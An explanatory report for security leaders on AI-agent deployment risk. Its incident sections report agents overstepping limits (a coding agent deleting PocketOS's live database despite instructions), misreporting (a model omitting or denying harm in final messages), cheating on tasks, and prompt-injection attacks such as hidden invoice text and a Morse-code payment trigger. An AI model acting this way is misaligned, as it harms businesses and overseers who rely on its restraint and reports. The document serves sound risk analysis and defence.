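# Business Risk and AI Agents: How Security Leaders Decide How Far to Deploy

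## What are AI agents, and what must a security leader decide?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions in other systems, such as sending payments or changing files. A chatbot built on the same model produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), uses a similar definition, counting as agents only systems that act in the real world and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own.

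An agent needs authority to do any of this. Its authority is the data it can reach and the actions it can take, including those it can take without asking a person. Agents are therefore a concern for the security leader, the executive responsible for a company's information security, usually called the chief information security officer (CISO).

### One invoice, from inbox to bank

Large companies already use agents in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, to check invoices against purchase orders, as Mills (2026) reported in *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*. Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for office furniture. A clerk can paste the text into a chatbot, which will pick out the amount, the due date and the bank details. The clerk must still open the accounting system, find the supplier, enter the payment and send it for release, which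 gives the clerk several chances to catch a misread amount before any money moves.

An accounts-payable agent handles an invoice from receipt to payment. It opens the mailbox, reads the invoice, and checks the supplier record to see whether the company knows the supplier and whether the bank account on the invoice matches the one on file. It then prepares and releases the payment, and the bank transfers the money.

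An agent works in a loop. The software gives the model a task and a list of available actions, such as "look up a supplier" or "create a payment". The model writes out the next action, the software executes it and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished. Each step depends on the previous ones, so if the model misreads a digit in the invoice, the agent pays the wrong amount unless a check catches the error first. Unlike the chatbot, the agent also needs standing access to a mailbox, the supplier records and the payment system.

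### Four levels of authority

A company does not have to hand over the whole run at once. It can stop the agent at any of four points.

| Level | What the agent does with the invoice | What a person still does | What the level adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Reads the invoice and supplier record, reports any mismatch | Prepares and releases the payment | Confidential data can leak; the report can be wrong |
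| Propose an action | Drafts the payment | Checks the draft, enters it and releases it | A plausible mistake reaches the clerk ready-made |
| Act after approval | Sets up the payment and releases it once a person agrees | Says yes or no | Safety depends on how carefully that person looks |
| Act alone | Releases the payment | Reviews the log afterwards | Money leaves before anyone looks, and one mistake can repeat |

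Even read-only access is often risky. Supplier files hold bank details and negotiated prices, and an agent that can read them can put them in a reply or report that reaches the wrong person. At the second level, the agent still cannot move money, but the clerk now reviews a completed form instead of working out the payment.

Companies can most easily fool themselves at the third level, where the agent now has live permission to pay and a person only clicks to approve. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of this arrangement. A clerk who has approved two hundred correct payments will probably only glance at the next one. Approval protects the company only if the screen shows what matters (for example, that the bank account is new) and the clerk has time to read it.

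Once an agent acts alone, the damage from a mistake depends on two properties of the surrounding systems. One is reversibility, or how quickly and completely the company can undo an action. Staff can restore a changed file from a backup, but a bank often cannot recover a transfer after the recipient has moved the money. The other is containment, which means limits on access, spending and connections that keep one failure from spreading. Without these limits, an agent that misreads one supplier's invoice format may misread five hundred invoices overnight.

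Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents that companies build in-house, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Feng and colleagues use five levels and name each after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch. The table's four levels sort agents by what they may do, because a security leader can enforce permissions far more easily than make users pay attention.

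### Why ordinary access controls fit agents badly

Ordinary access controls determine whether an account may open a file or use a function. That is enough for conventional software, because a programmer has fixed in advance what the program will do with its permission. An agent's actions depend on how its model interprets text, so an agent with permission to release payments can release the wrong one if the model misreads a document, and the access controls will allow it.

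The agent may also complete a task in a way that nobody foresaw. In McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, a panel of directors and CISOs, the moderator Rich Isenberg compared an agent to a two-year-old who walks down the hallway as asked but draws on the walls on the way. Suppose a manager tells an accounts-payable agent to clear all overdue invoices by Friday. The agent finds one with no matching supplier record, so it creates the record in order to pay. Finance departments have long had one employee add suppliers and another pay them, so that fraud requires two people. An agent with both permissions can do both jobs without breaking any access rule, which removes that safeguard.

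Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text planted in something an agent reads, such as an email, makes it follow an outsider's instructions. This works because the model receives the company's instructions and whatever it is reading as one run of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from information. For example, a fraudster could send an invoice with a line in white text on a white background, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the record needs updating before payment. A clerk would not see the line, but the agent may act on it. The fraudster would not need to steal a password, and the log would record a valid account making a change it had permission to make.

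The important limits therefore belong outside the agent. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports the same advice from Amazon's cloud business AWS, which interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations and warns that agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules". AWS sells the systems on which many agents run, but the reasoning does not depend on trusting AWS. An agent may fail to follow an instruction that forbids payments to new bank accounts, but a payment system that refuses such payments will block them whatever the agent has read.

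### Who decides what

The business unit that wants the benefit of an agent should also answer for the result. In the invoice case, that is the finance department, which gains the saved hours. The consultancy Deloitte recommends that each significant use of AI have a named business owner, a technical owner and someone who oversees the risk, and a written list of who may approve or pause the deployment. The security leader advises and sets the security controls "without becoming the default owner of the business outcome".

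That last condition matters because a security leader who bears the losses without sharing in the gains has every incentive to refuse, while a business unit in the opposite position will tend to agree to anything. Many companies have not sorted this out. Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at large organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, and only 49% reported having a CISO, up from 31% in 2023, so another executive has to do this work in the rest.

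The board sets the risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of loss it has agreed to risk in pursuit of the company's aims. Guy Gecht, who chairs the board of Logitech, told the McKinsey panel that a board's job is to see that the company moves fast enough to benefit from AI, with clear limits where failure is unacceptable. But the CISO of a large Japanese financial group told Deloitte that in many organisations nobody has really defined the appetite for cyber risk. A security leader may therefore have to draft one for the board to amend, in terms that a payment system can enforce. For example, the board might accept small errors that the company can recover within a month, but allow no payment above a fixed sum without review. The security leader can set that sum as a limit in the system, whereas a statement such as "We have a low tolerance for payment fraud" is too vague to enforce.

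### Block, pilot, deploy narrowly or deploy widely

A company has four choices for any proposed agent. It can block the agent, forbidding its use and cutting off its access. It can run a pilot, a limited trial with a capped cost and a stated end, to learn before committing. It can deploy narrowly, making the agent part of normal work only within set bounds, such as repeat invoices from long-standing suppliers. Or it can deploy widely, across departments and types of invoice.

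How widely to run an agent and how much authority to give it are separate decisions. An agent that only reads invoices in every office may put less at risk than one that pays them on its own in a single office. A company can make these decisions differently for each use, and most will have to, since a calendar assistant and a payment agent have little in common beyond the model. The section on how much authority agents should have covers the rules for expanding an agent's authority.

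Blocking an agent does not eliminate the risk, because some employees use AI tools that the company has not authorised, a practice often called shadow AI. Markovic describes organisations in the AWS interviews where a two-week experiment waits a month for approval, and some teams stop asking. Official statistics also suggest unapproved use. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, found in mid-2026 that 55% of employed people used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses with ten or more staff reported using it. The two groups are not quite comparable, and some of the gap is study or private use. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) also found workers using AI at firms that had not formally adopted it. None of these figures separates agents from other AI tools, but a security leader who blocks an agent should expect some employees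 to use unapproved tools instead.

### How widely companies use agents

The most useful figure for 2026 comes from a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, which collected 1,719 responses between 4 May and 8 June. At organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share was 22%, essentially unchanged. "Scaling" can mean a single department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* highlights the survey's results by function, the highest of which is 12%, for IT. McKinsey paid for the survey and sells advice on adopting AI.

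Other polls give much higher numbers. Genpact, which sells what it calls "Agentic Operations", surveyed 2,005 senior decision-makers at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more and reported the result in *79% of Enterprises Report AI Agents in Production* (2026). But respondents could count chatbots and office assistants as agents, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026), and only 20% said their organisations used agents broadly and consistently.

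Surveys without a vendor behind them rarely cover agents. The closest is from the French central bank, which questioned some 7,000 firms outside retail and wholesale trade between 25 February and 3 April 2026. Genre and Parpais (2026), in *AI is gaining ground in French firms*, report that 67% of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and that 25% of those used tools in a category covering coding tools, AI agents and the like. That is about 17% of firms with 20 or more employees, and the share using agents must be lower if firms answered the question as the bank meant it.

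Executives' answers can mislead even when the survey's sponsor has nothing to sell. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of US firms used AI, while the Atlanta Fed, which asks senior executives, estimated that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. Much of the gap arises because the Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and more than half of US firms have fewer than five employees, whereas the Atlanta Fed gives large employers more weight. Differences in wording also contribute, and Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

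Vendor surveys have all of these problems, and the sponsor also chooses the questions and the sample, and often sells the remedy for whatever shortfall the survey finds. Nobody audits the answers, either. Official surveys have faults too (about 10% of the businesses approached answered the Census questions that Bonney and colleagues analysed), but no product's sales depend on the results. A vendor's figure is best treated as a rough ceiling, and a change between two rounds of the same survey is more trustworthy than the figure from either round.

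The polls are even weaker evidence of how much authority companies give agents. In Genpact's *Autonomy Requires Trust in AI*, only 22% of organisations were comfortable with agents having broad autonomy or autonomy over a whole domain. Genpact's April 2026 announcement gives the sample as 545 executives in 11 industries. Yet the trade news site CIO Dive cites a June report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. Both results can be true if one group took "autonomy" to mean releasing payments and the other took it to mean sorting emails.

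*Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a sharper question from the news site VentureBeat, which asked whether companies would let agents change live systems based on automated tests, with no human review. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that said they already allowed some such changes or would within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. A drop that large in one month may reflect differences in who answered as much as any change of mind.

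### Two events that can take the choice away

Regulators may soon make this decision for the company. A new rule can forbid a use of agents, or require controls by a date the company didn't choose. Regulators can also interpret existing law to cover agents. Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that the authority would apply its existing regime for senior managers to agents, holding bosses responsible for wrongdoing.

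A serious incident can have a faster effect, even if it happens at another company. Gecht told the McKinsey panel about asking fellow directors on two boards how to avoid a repeat after another firm's faulty software update caused a global outage in 2024. A review of crisis planning followed. If another company's agent fails badly enough, a worried board may want all of its own company's agents switched off the same day, including the harmless ones. The security leader can offer a narrower response only with a current list of the company's agents that shows who owns each one, what it may do alone and how long it takes to cut off its access.

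## What has gone wrong when companies used agents?

Most of what outsiders know about agent failures comes from news stories, company statements and security researchers' reports. In 2026 two research groups catalogued such reports. The catalogues show in some detail how agents fail and which failures hurt someone, but not how often a typical agent fails.

### What the incident catalogues contain

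The larger catalogue is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, software-vulnerability advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidate reports, merged the duplicates and kept 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needed a source and a quotation from it establishing the event. One person decided the labels and a second checked them while able to see the first person's choices, which catches mistakes but does not test whether two people working independently would agree. The researchers' employer sells agent-security products.

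A generative AI agent took the action in 336 of the records, and somebody suffered real harm in 81 of those (24%). That share depends mostly on how events became public, so Kumar and colleagues reject reading it as the chance that a deployed agent will do damage. In the whole registry, 285 records are research demonstrations or product flaws made public through responsible disclosure, and only five of these involved real harm. The other 202 are attacks seen in the wild and failures without an attacker, and 179 of these involved real harm. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations, the 24% would fall without any company's agents becoming safer. A few prolific publishers also affect the share, which rises to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records.

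The records are poor evidence that requiring approval prevents harm. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records on fully autonomous agents and in only 8% of those on agents that needed approval, but 23 of the 25 records in the second group are demonstrations or disclosed flaws.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built the other catalogue, ROGUE-AI, and simulated many of its incidents. They used AI agents to find reports and compare each with the most detailed source available. Of 253 reports, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, date or model name, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two had a headline saying an agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found that human error was the cause. After further exclusions, 199 incidents remained.

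Wang and colleagues count 13 incidents with no attacker in 2025 and 77 between January and October 2026, roughly a sevenfold increase in the monthly rate. Incidents with an attacker grew only from 50 to 59, an increase of roughly 40% in the monthly rate. Only 72 of the 199 incidents caused harm in the wild. Of the other 127, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 28 come from AI developers' own evaluations, and 10 are attack campaigns described in threat reports. The harmful incidents include 62 of the 90 with no attacker, and most of the remaining 28 must come from developers' evaluations. Part of the rise may therefore reflect developers publishing more about their tests.

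| Main root cause in ROGUE-AI | What the agent did | All 199 incidents | The 72 with harm in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Followed an outsider's text, as in prompt injection | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step that a human process would have limited or confirmed | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Left its assigned scope to reach its goal | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
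| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 | 7 |

Wrong targets and unchecked authority account for 44 of the 72 real-world cases of harm, although research focuses mainly on prompt injection. AI models assigned these causes from summaries of the reports. When another model labelled the 72 cases without seeing the first labels, it chose the same cause in 55 of them, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact counts.

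The small number of harmful attacks is also less reassuring than it looks, because some may go unnoticed. A company notices a missing database within minutes, but it may never notice that an agent has sent a customer list to a stranger. Data loss was the most common harm in the 72 cases, occurring in 32 of them, while disclosure of data occurred in 10. The catalogue also covers some kinds of agent better than others. Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents, while payment and trading agents account for ten, too few to say much about an agent in accounts payable.

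### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its live database with the cloud provider Railway and used the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account of what happened is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane.

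On 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Nobody had asked it to touch the live database. It could read files on the developer's computer, and one unrelated file contained an access token, which works like a password between programs. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also let its holder delete live data. Crane says nobody at the company knew this.

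The agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found the token and sent Railway a single delete command, which Railway's system executed without asking for confirmation. In nine seconds, the command deleted the live database and the backups attached to the same volume. The agent had standing instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

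When renters arrived to collect cars the next morning, PocketOS's customers had no record of them. The company restored the newest backup it could reach, which was three months old, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

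Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. Railway also changed its system so that customers have 48 hours to undo a deletion made this way.

The two companies still disagree about the causes. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's reply that narrower tokens existed and PocketOS's had the widest scope available, although the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also complained that Railway stored backups in the same place as the data, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps disaster backups off-site.

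Both may be right about the backups, because a copy the provider holds is of little use to a customer who has no right to it. Another customer had asked Railway to recover a volume deleted the same way on 13 April. A Railway employee replied in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that such deletions were immediate and permanent. PocketOS could not have counted on getting its data back, although it did.

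Nobody has independently established why the agent deleted anything. Crane published what he called its confession, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. A model produces such an explanation after the action, and it need not match what led to the action. For this reason, Wang and colleagues disregarded agents' accounts of themselves. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

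Early reports can also misstate the loss. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long Railway had gone without giving a clear answer about recovery. Customers were working again by then, with gaps in their data, and the missing data came back two days after the post. A security leader who uses the case to estimate a possible loss should count a weekend of disruption and the repair work as the actual loss, and permanent loss of three months' records as something that could have happened.

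### A payment triggered by Morse code

One of the attacks in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, which the crypto news site CryptoSlate reported in 2026, involved a cryptocurrency wallet belonging to Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. A separate AI agent was authorised to send tokens from it. A trader posted a message in Morse code on X, Grok relayed it, and the agent treated the result as an instruction to pay and sent billions of tokens. The trader never had the wallet's private key, the secret that normally authorises a transfer.

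The business effect is harder to state than at PocketOS. The dollar value of "billions of tokens" depends on the token's price, which may be a tiny fraction of a cent and can change quickly. When another agent mistakenly sent a large number of such tokens to a stranger in February 2026, with no attacker involved, one news site valued the transfer at $250,000 and another at $442,000. No bank can reverse a crypto transfer, so recovery generally depends on the recipient sending the tokens back. The final loss in the Grok case remains unsettled, as does who should bear it.

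It is also unclear how much the model was at fault. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident offline and ran five current models through it. None of them made the transfer, though a small older model, Llama-3.1-8B, did. They conclude that current models no longer make this mistake, but they ran each model only a few times, and by their own calculation, no failures in 15 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 20%. A real attacker can also keep rewording the message until one version works.

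Kumar and colleagues list a case closer to ordinary business software. Someone used an exposed release token (a credential for publishing software) to publish an unauthorised version of a package. The registry classes the event as one in which the agent acted. Such a failure can spread from the company that runs the agent to anyone who installs the package.

### What laboratory tests add

Tests avoid one weakness of incident reports because the tester knows how many times the agent ran. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its tests. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte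 file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The developer's name doesn't predict the rate well, since two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. A company that has approved "Gemini" has therefore approved models that cheat at quite different rates, and it should repeat its own checks whenever a supplier changes the model in a product.

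These percentages measure how often agents cheated in scenarios Gray Swan chose because they offered an opportunity to cheat. They aren't yearly loss rates, and nobody knows what share of a company's work resembles those scenarios. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a year and ten of them offer a similar opportunity. At 62.8%, the company should expect about six cases of cheating a year, and at 0.8%, about one every twelve years. If 1,000 tasks offer the opportunity, it should expect about 628 or eight cases a year. Most cases might cost the company nothing, or in one the agent might delete the only copy of a contract, depending on what it can access. The next section covers how to estimate the cost of these cases.

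ROGUE-AI's simulations more closely resemble real accidents. Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 reported incidents, nearly all with a control version that removed only the suspected cause. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, and the suspected cause was that development work shared a database with the live site. In the replication, running the software's tests wipes the live data, while in the control version the tests use a temporary database. Across all replications, the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, and in at most 1% of control runs.

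Those rates also apply only where the hazard is present, but comparing versions is still informative. Differences between the replicated situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. This can be reconciled with Gray Swan's wide range, because the five models had fairly similar harm rates and the simulations mostly tested whether an agent notices a hazard, not whether it takes a forbidden shortcut. Choosing a better model may therefore greatly reduce cheating but still leave the agent likely to run a routine command against the wrong database.

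An average failure rate can hide this kind of hazard. The researchers ran ten of the simulated incidents in two commercial coding tools, Codex CLI and Claude Code, and each tool caused harm in three of 30 runs, or 10%. All the harm came from one incident, in which both tools copied empty placeholders for files stored online and then deleted the originals every time. The 10% average is therefore far too low for a company whose staff keep documents in that kind of storage, and far too high for a company that doesn't use it.

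### The missing denominator

Calculating a failure rate from a count of incidents requires knowing how many times agents ran, including the runs in which nothing went wrong. Nobody has that number for companies as a whole. The sevenfold rise in incidents without an attacker would mean a growing risk per task if agents did twice as much work in 2026 as in 2025, and a shrinking risk if they did ten times as much. The McKinsey survey found that more large companies are scaling agents, but that doesn't show how much more work agents did, because a company can go from a hundred runs a day to a million without changing its survey answer.

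The count of failures is also incomplete. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, compared two long-established public databases of AI incidents. One had 20 entries with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six incidents appeared in both. Each database lacked most of the incidents in the other, and neither shows how many are missing from both.

Small failures are especially likely to go unrecorded, since journalists have little reason to write about an agent that misfiled a document. Reward Hacking in the Wild, a project that collects complaints from public forums and software bug reports, gives some idea of what the catalogues leave out. Its *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* rates 40.7% of 3,607 reports as negligible, 38.1% as minor and 3.4% as severe. An AI model assigned the ratings, nobody has verified the reports, and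 the collection includes only failures that annoyed people enough to post about them.

Companies sometimes do not know that their agents have caused harm. In the ROGUE-AI simulations, one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs, so a manager who read only that message would have missed more than half of them. Other companies know about the harm but do not disclose it. The public learned about the incident at PocketOS because its founder chose to post about it.

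The recorded count of agent failures is too low because some failures go unreported. Successes also go unrecorded, which makes agents look more dangerous than they are. Security leaders don't know how many of either are missing, so they can't correct a published figure by adding a safety margin.

### How a loose definition raises a figure

Surveys give rates, but only as a share of the people who answered. In a 2026 survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), 65% of respondents reported that agents had acted outside their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). EMA questioned 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, but some of the organisations were only evaluating agents.

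"Outside its intended scope" can describe an agent that opens a folder it shouldn't or one that deletes a database. According to TechInformed, 29% of respondents reported a measurable impact on the organisation, and 36% reported a near miss that somebody caught in time. The headline figure of 65% combines the two, so less than half of it reflects events with a measurable effect, which can range from a brief data exposure to a large financial loss. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* instead presents the 29% as a share of the 65%, which would be only 19% of all respondents. But the two parts add up to 65% only if both are shares of the whole sample.

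Another vendor-funded survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), paid for by the agent-security company Zenity, reports that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Only 8% of respondents said their agents never did so, according to the release on Business Wire, so how common the problem appears depends on which figure a writer quotes.

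The EMA figure may also be too low, because about 47% of respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, and 46% could not easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. Those respondents could report only the failures they happened to notice. The survey also counts organisations, so a company with one stray action in a million runs counts the same as a company whose agents go astray every day.

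A company can get a better denominator from its own logs. For an accounts-payable agent, the finance department can count the invoices handled, the errors clerks caught, the wrong payments that went out and the money recovered. If the agent has handled 3,000 invoices without a wrong payment, then by a standard statistical rule the upper limit on its true rate of wrong payments is about three divided by 3,000, or one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. This limit holds only while the invoices stay similar and the errors are independent of one another. It doesn't cover a fraudster who starts sending invoices next month or a change of model.

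## How can agent risk be put in money terms?

A company can tell from its own logs how often an agent fails. Its board also needs to know what the failures would cost and whether the agent earns enough to justify that cost. A loss scenario links failures to their cost by describing one event that could happen and what the company would lose.

### From a technical finding to a loss scenario

Suppose a tester reports that the accounts-payable agent is vulnerable to prompt injection. Most agents that read email are vulnerable to some degree, and the board can't base a decision on that alone. The security leader can turn this finding into a loss scenario by specifying five things.

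| Part of the scenario | Accounts-payable example |
|---|---|
| Agent | The agent that reads invoices and releases payments on its own |
| Event | A fraudster's email makes it change a supplier's bank details and pay the fraudster |
| Business process | Supplier payments |
| Kinds of cost | Stolen money, investigation, legal advice, a supplier who is still unpaid |
| Owner | The finance director |

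With estimates added, this becomes a statement the board can act on: "We expect fraudsters to trick the payment agent about twice in five years, costing us $60,000 each time. There is also a 2% chance each year of losing $5 million. Finance can cut both risks by three-quarters for $40,000 a year." Directors can approve the money, accept the risk or take away the agent's power to pay. The figures are invented, and the worked example below explains them.

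A scenario has to be narrow enough to estimate. "AI data breach" covers both a leaked price list and a stolen customer database, and no single frequency or cost fits both. Most agents therefore need several scenarios. Some should involve no attacker, since wrong targets and unchecked authority caused most of the real-world harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. For example, the accounts-payable agent might pay a batch of invoices twice after a software fault. Suppliers would usually return the money, so the loss would be much smaller than a theft of the same amount.

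### The FAIR method, step by step

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating the range of possible losses from a loss scenario. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss", so an analyst estimates both and combines them.

Analysts first estimate frequency, which is the number of attempts in a year multiplied by the share that succeed. If they lack data on either, they can break it down further. The number of attempts depends on how often attackers come within reach of the system and how likely they are to act when they do. The success rate depends on the attackers' skill compared with the strength of the company's controls. Analysts can stop at whatever level they have data for, so a company that already counts fraudulent invoices doesn't need to estimate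 how many fraudsters know its email address. The source of harm can also be a machine or an accident, so the method covers an agent's own mistakes.

The analyst then estimates the size of the loss. FAIR sorts costs into six forms: lost productivity, the cost of responding, replacement of lost assets, fines and legal judgments, damage to reputation, and loss of competitive advantage. Some costs follow directly from the event, but others depend on how customers, regulators or business partners react, so the analyst also estimates how likely those costs are. If one theft in ten leads to a lawsuit costing $200,000, lawsuits add an average of $20,000 to the cost of each theft.

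Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so analysts estimate each one as a range. An analyst might estimate 5 to 60 attacks a year, a success rate of 0.5% to 5%, and a loss of $20,000 to $200,000 per successful attack. Multiplying the three low ends gives a loss of $500 a year, and multiplying the three high ends gives $600,000. Neither result is likely, because each requires all three inputs to be at the same extreme at once.

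A simulation shows how likely the results in between are. A computer picks a value from each range, works out the losses for one imaginary year, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst must also choose the shape of each range, meaning how probable the values near the ends are compared with those in the middle. FAIR leaves that choice open, but The Open Group, a standards body, gives guidance in a risk-analysis standard based on FAIR. The choice can change the results greatly, because a shape with a long upper tail produces far more very large losses.

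The simulation estimates the chance that a year's losses will exceed any given amount. If losses exceed $1 million in 200 of 10,000 simulated years, the estimated yearly chance of such a loss is 2%. A board can compare this with its risk appetite if it has stated that appetite in the same form, such as "no more than a 1% chance each year of losing over $1 million".

### The accounts-payable agent, costed

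The example below uses single values in place of ranges so that a reader can check it by hand. All the inputs are invented.

Fraudsters send the agent 20 malicious invoices a year, and 2% of them succeed, an average of 0.4 frauds a year. Each costs $60,000, so the expected loss from routine fraud is $24,000 a year. There is also a 2% chance each year that the agent changes the bank details of many suppliers and the next payment run sends $5 million to the fraudster. This severe loss adds $100,000 to the expected annual loss, for a total of $124,000. The agent saves the finance department $300,000 a year, so the company's average net gain is $176,000 a year.

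The company can also buy a control for $40,000 a year. The payment system would hold any payment to a newly changed bank account until a clerk phones the supplier. Suppose the control cuts the success rate to 0.5% and the yearly chance of the severe loss to 0.5%.

| | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from routine fraud | $24,000 | $6,000 |
| Expected loss from the severe event | $100,000 | $25,000 |
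| Total expected loss | $124,000 | $31,000 |
| Cost of the control | $0 | $40,000 |
| Benefit of the agent | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Net benefit | $176,000 | $229,000 |
| Chance of the severe loss within five years | 9.6% | 2.5% |

The control costs $40,000 a year and reduces the expected annual loss by $93,000, a net gain of $53,000 a year. The five-year figures are based on the chance of avoiding a severe loss in all five years. Without the control, that chance is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one severe loss. The calculation assumes that the annual risk stays the same and that one year's outcome does not affect the next.

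Annual losses would rarely be close to the $124,000 average. The company would lose nothing in about 65 years out of 100. It would lose less than the average in about 97, and at least $5 million in about two. Good years are therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe. At the estimated 2% annual chance of a severe loss, a company has a 94% chance of going three years without one.

The average also doesn't show whether the company could survive the loss. A 2% chance of losing $5 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $100,000, but a company with $3 million in the bank could pay $100,000 and might not survive losing $5 million. The severe loss therefore needs to be listed separately, with its own limit. A board that allows no more than a 1% yearly chance of losing over $1 million would accept this agent only with the control, whatever the net benefit.

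### Where real inputs come from

The company has the best evidence for several of the inputs. Its email filters and fraud reports show roughly how many false invoices arrive, and its ledger shows the size of a typical payment. The finance department can measure the hours the agent saves, though these are worth money only if the company uses the time or avoids hiring.

The success rate has to come from testing. Suppose the security team sends the agent 200 test invoices containing hidden instructions, and four of the attacks work. The measured rate is 2%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could easily be from 0.5% to 5%. Real fraudsters may also write better attacks than the testers did.

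Insurance claims offer a useful check on the cost of a fraud. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) draws on about 38,000 paid cyber-insurance claims in the United States. Verizon sells security services, but the data come from insurers. In business email compromise, a fraudster often poses as a supplier and asks the victim to pay into a new bank account. The median loss from this type of fraud was in the mid-$50,000s, with occasional losses of $10 million. The true losses may be higher, since the claims cover only what was insured, but the study leaves out claims too small to exceed the policy's deductible, which raises the median.

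Verizon also points out that the value of the redirected invoices limits what this kind of fraudster can steal at once. By the same reasoning, the severe loss can be no larger than what the agent could pay out before somebody noticed. A daily payment limit lowers that maximum, and the security leader can find the limit in the payment system's settings.

In published data, severe losses make up a much larger share of cyber claims from large companies than from smaller ones. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) reports that 0.7% of claims from companies with revenue below $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24% from larger companies. Part of the gap may arise because large companies often have higher deductibles and claim only for bigger losses.

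Expected loss is the frequency of incidents multiplied by the mean loss, but most published "typical" losses are medians. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), sponsored by a US government agency, examines publicly reported security incidents. For 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000, but the mean was $14 million because a few enormous losses pulled it up. One loss in 20 exceeded $32 million. An analyst who used the median would underestimate the expected loss by a factor of about 23.

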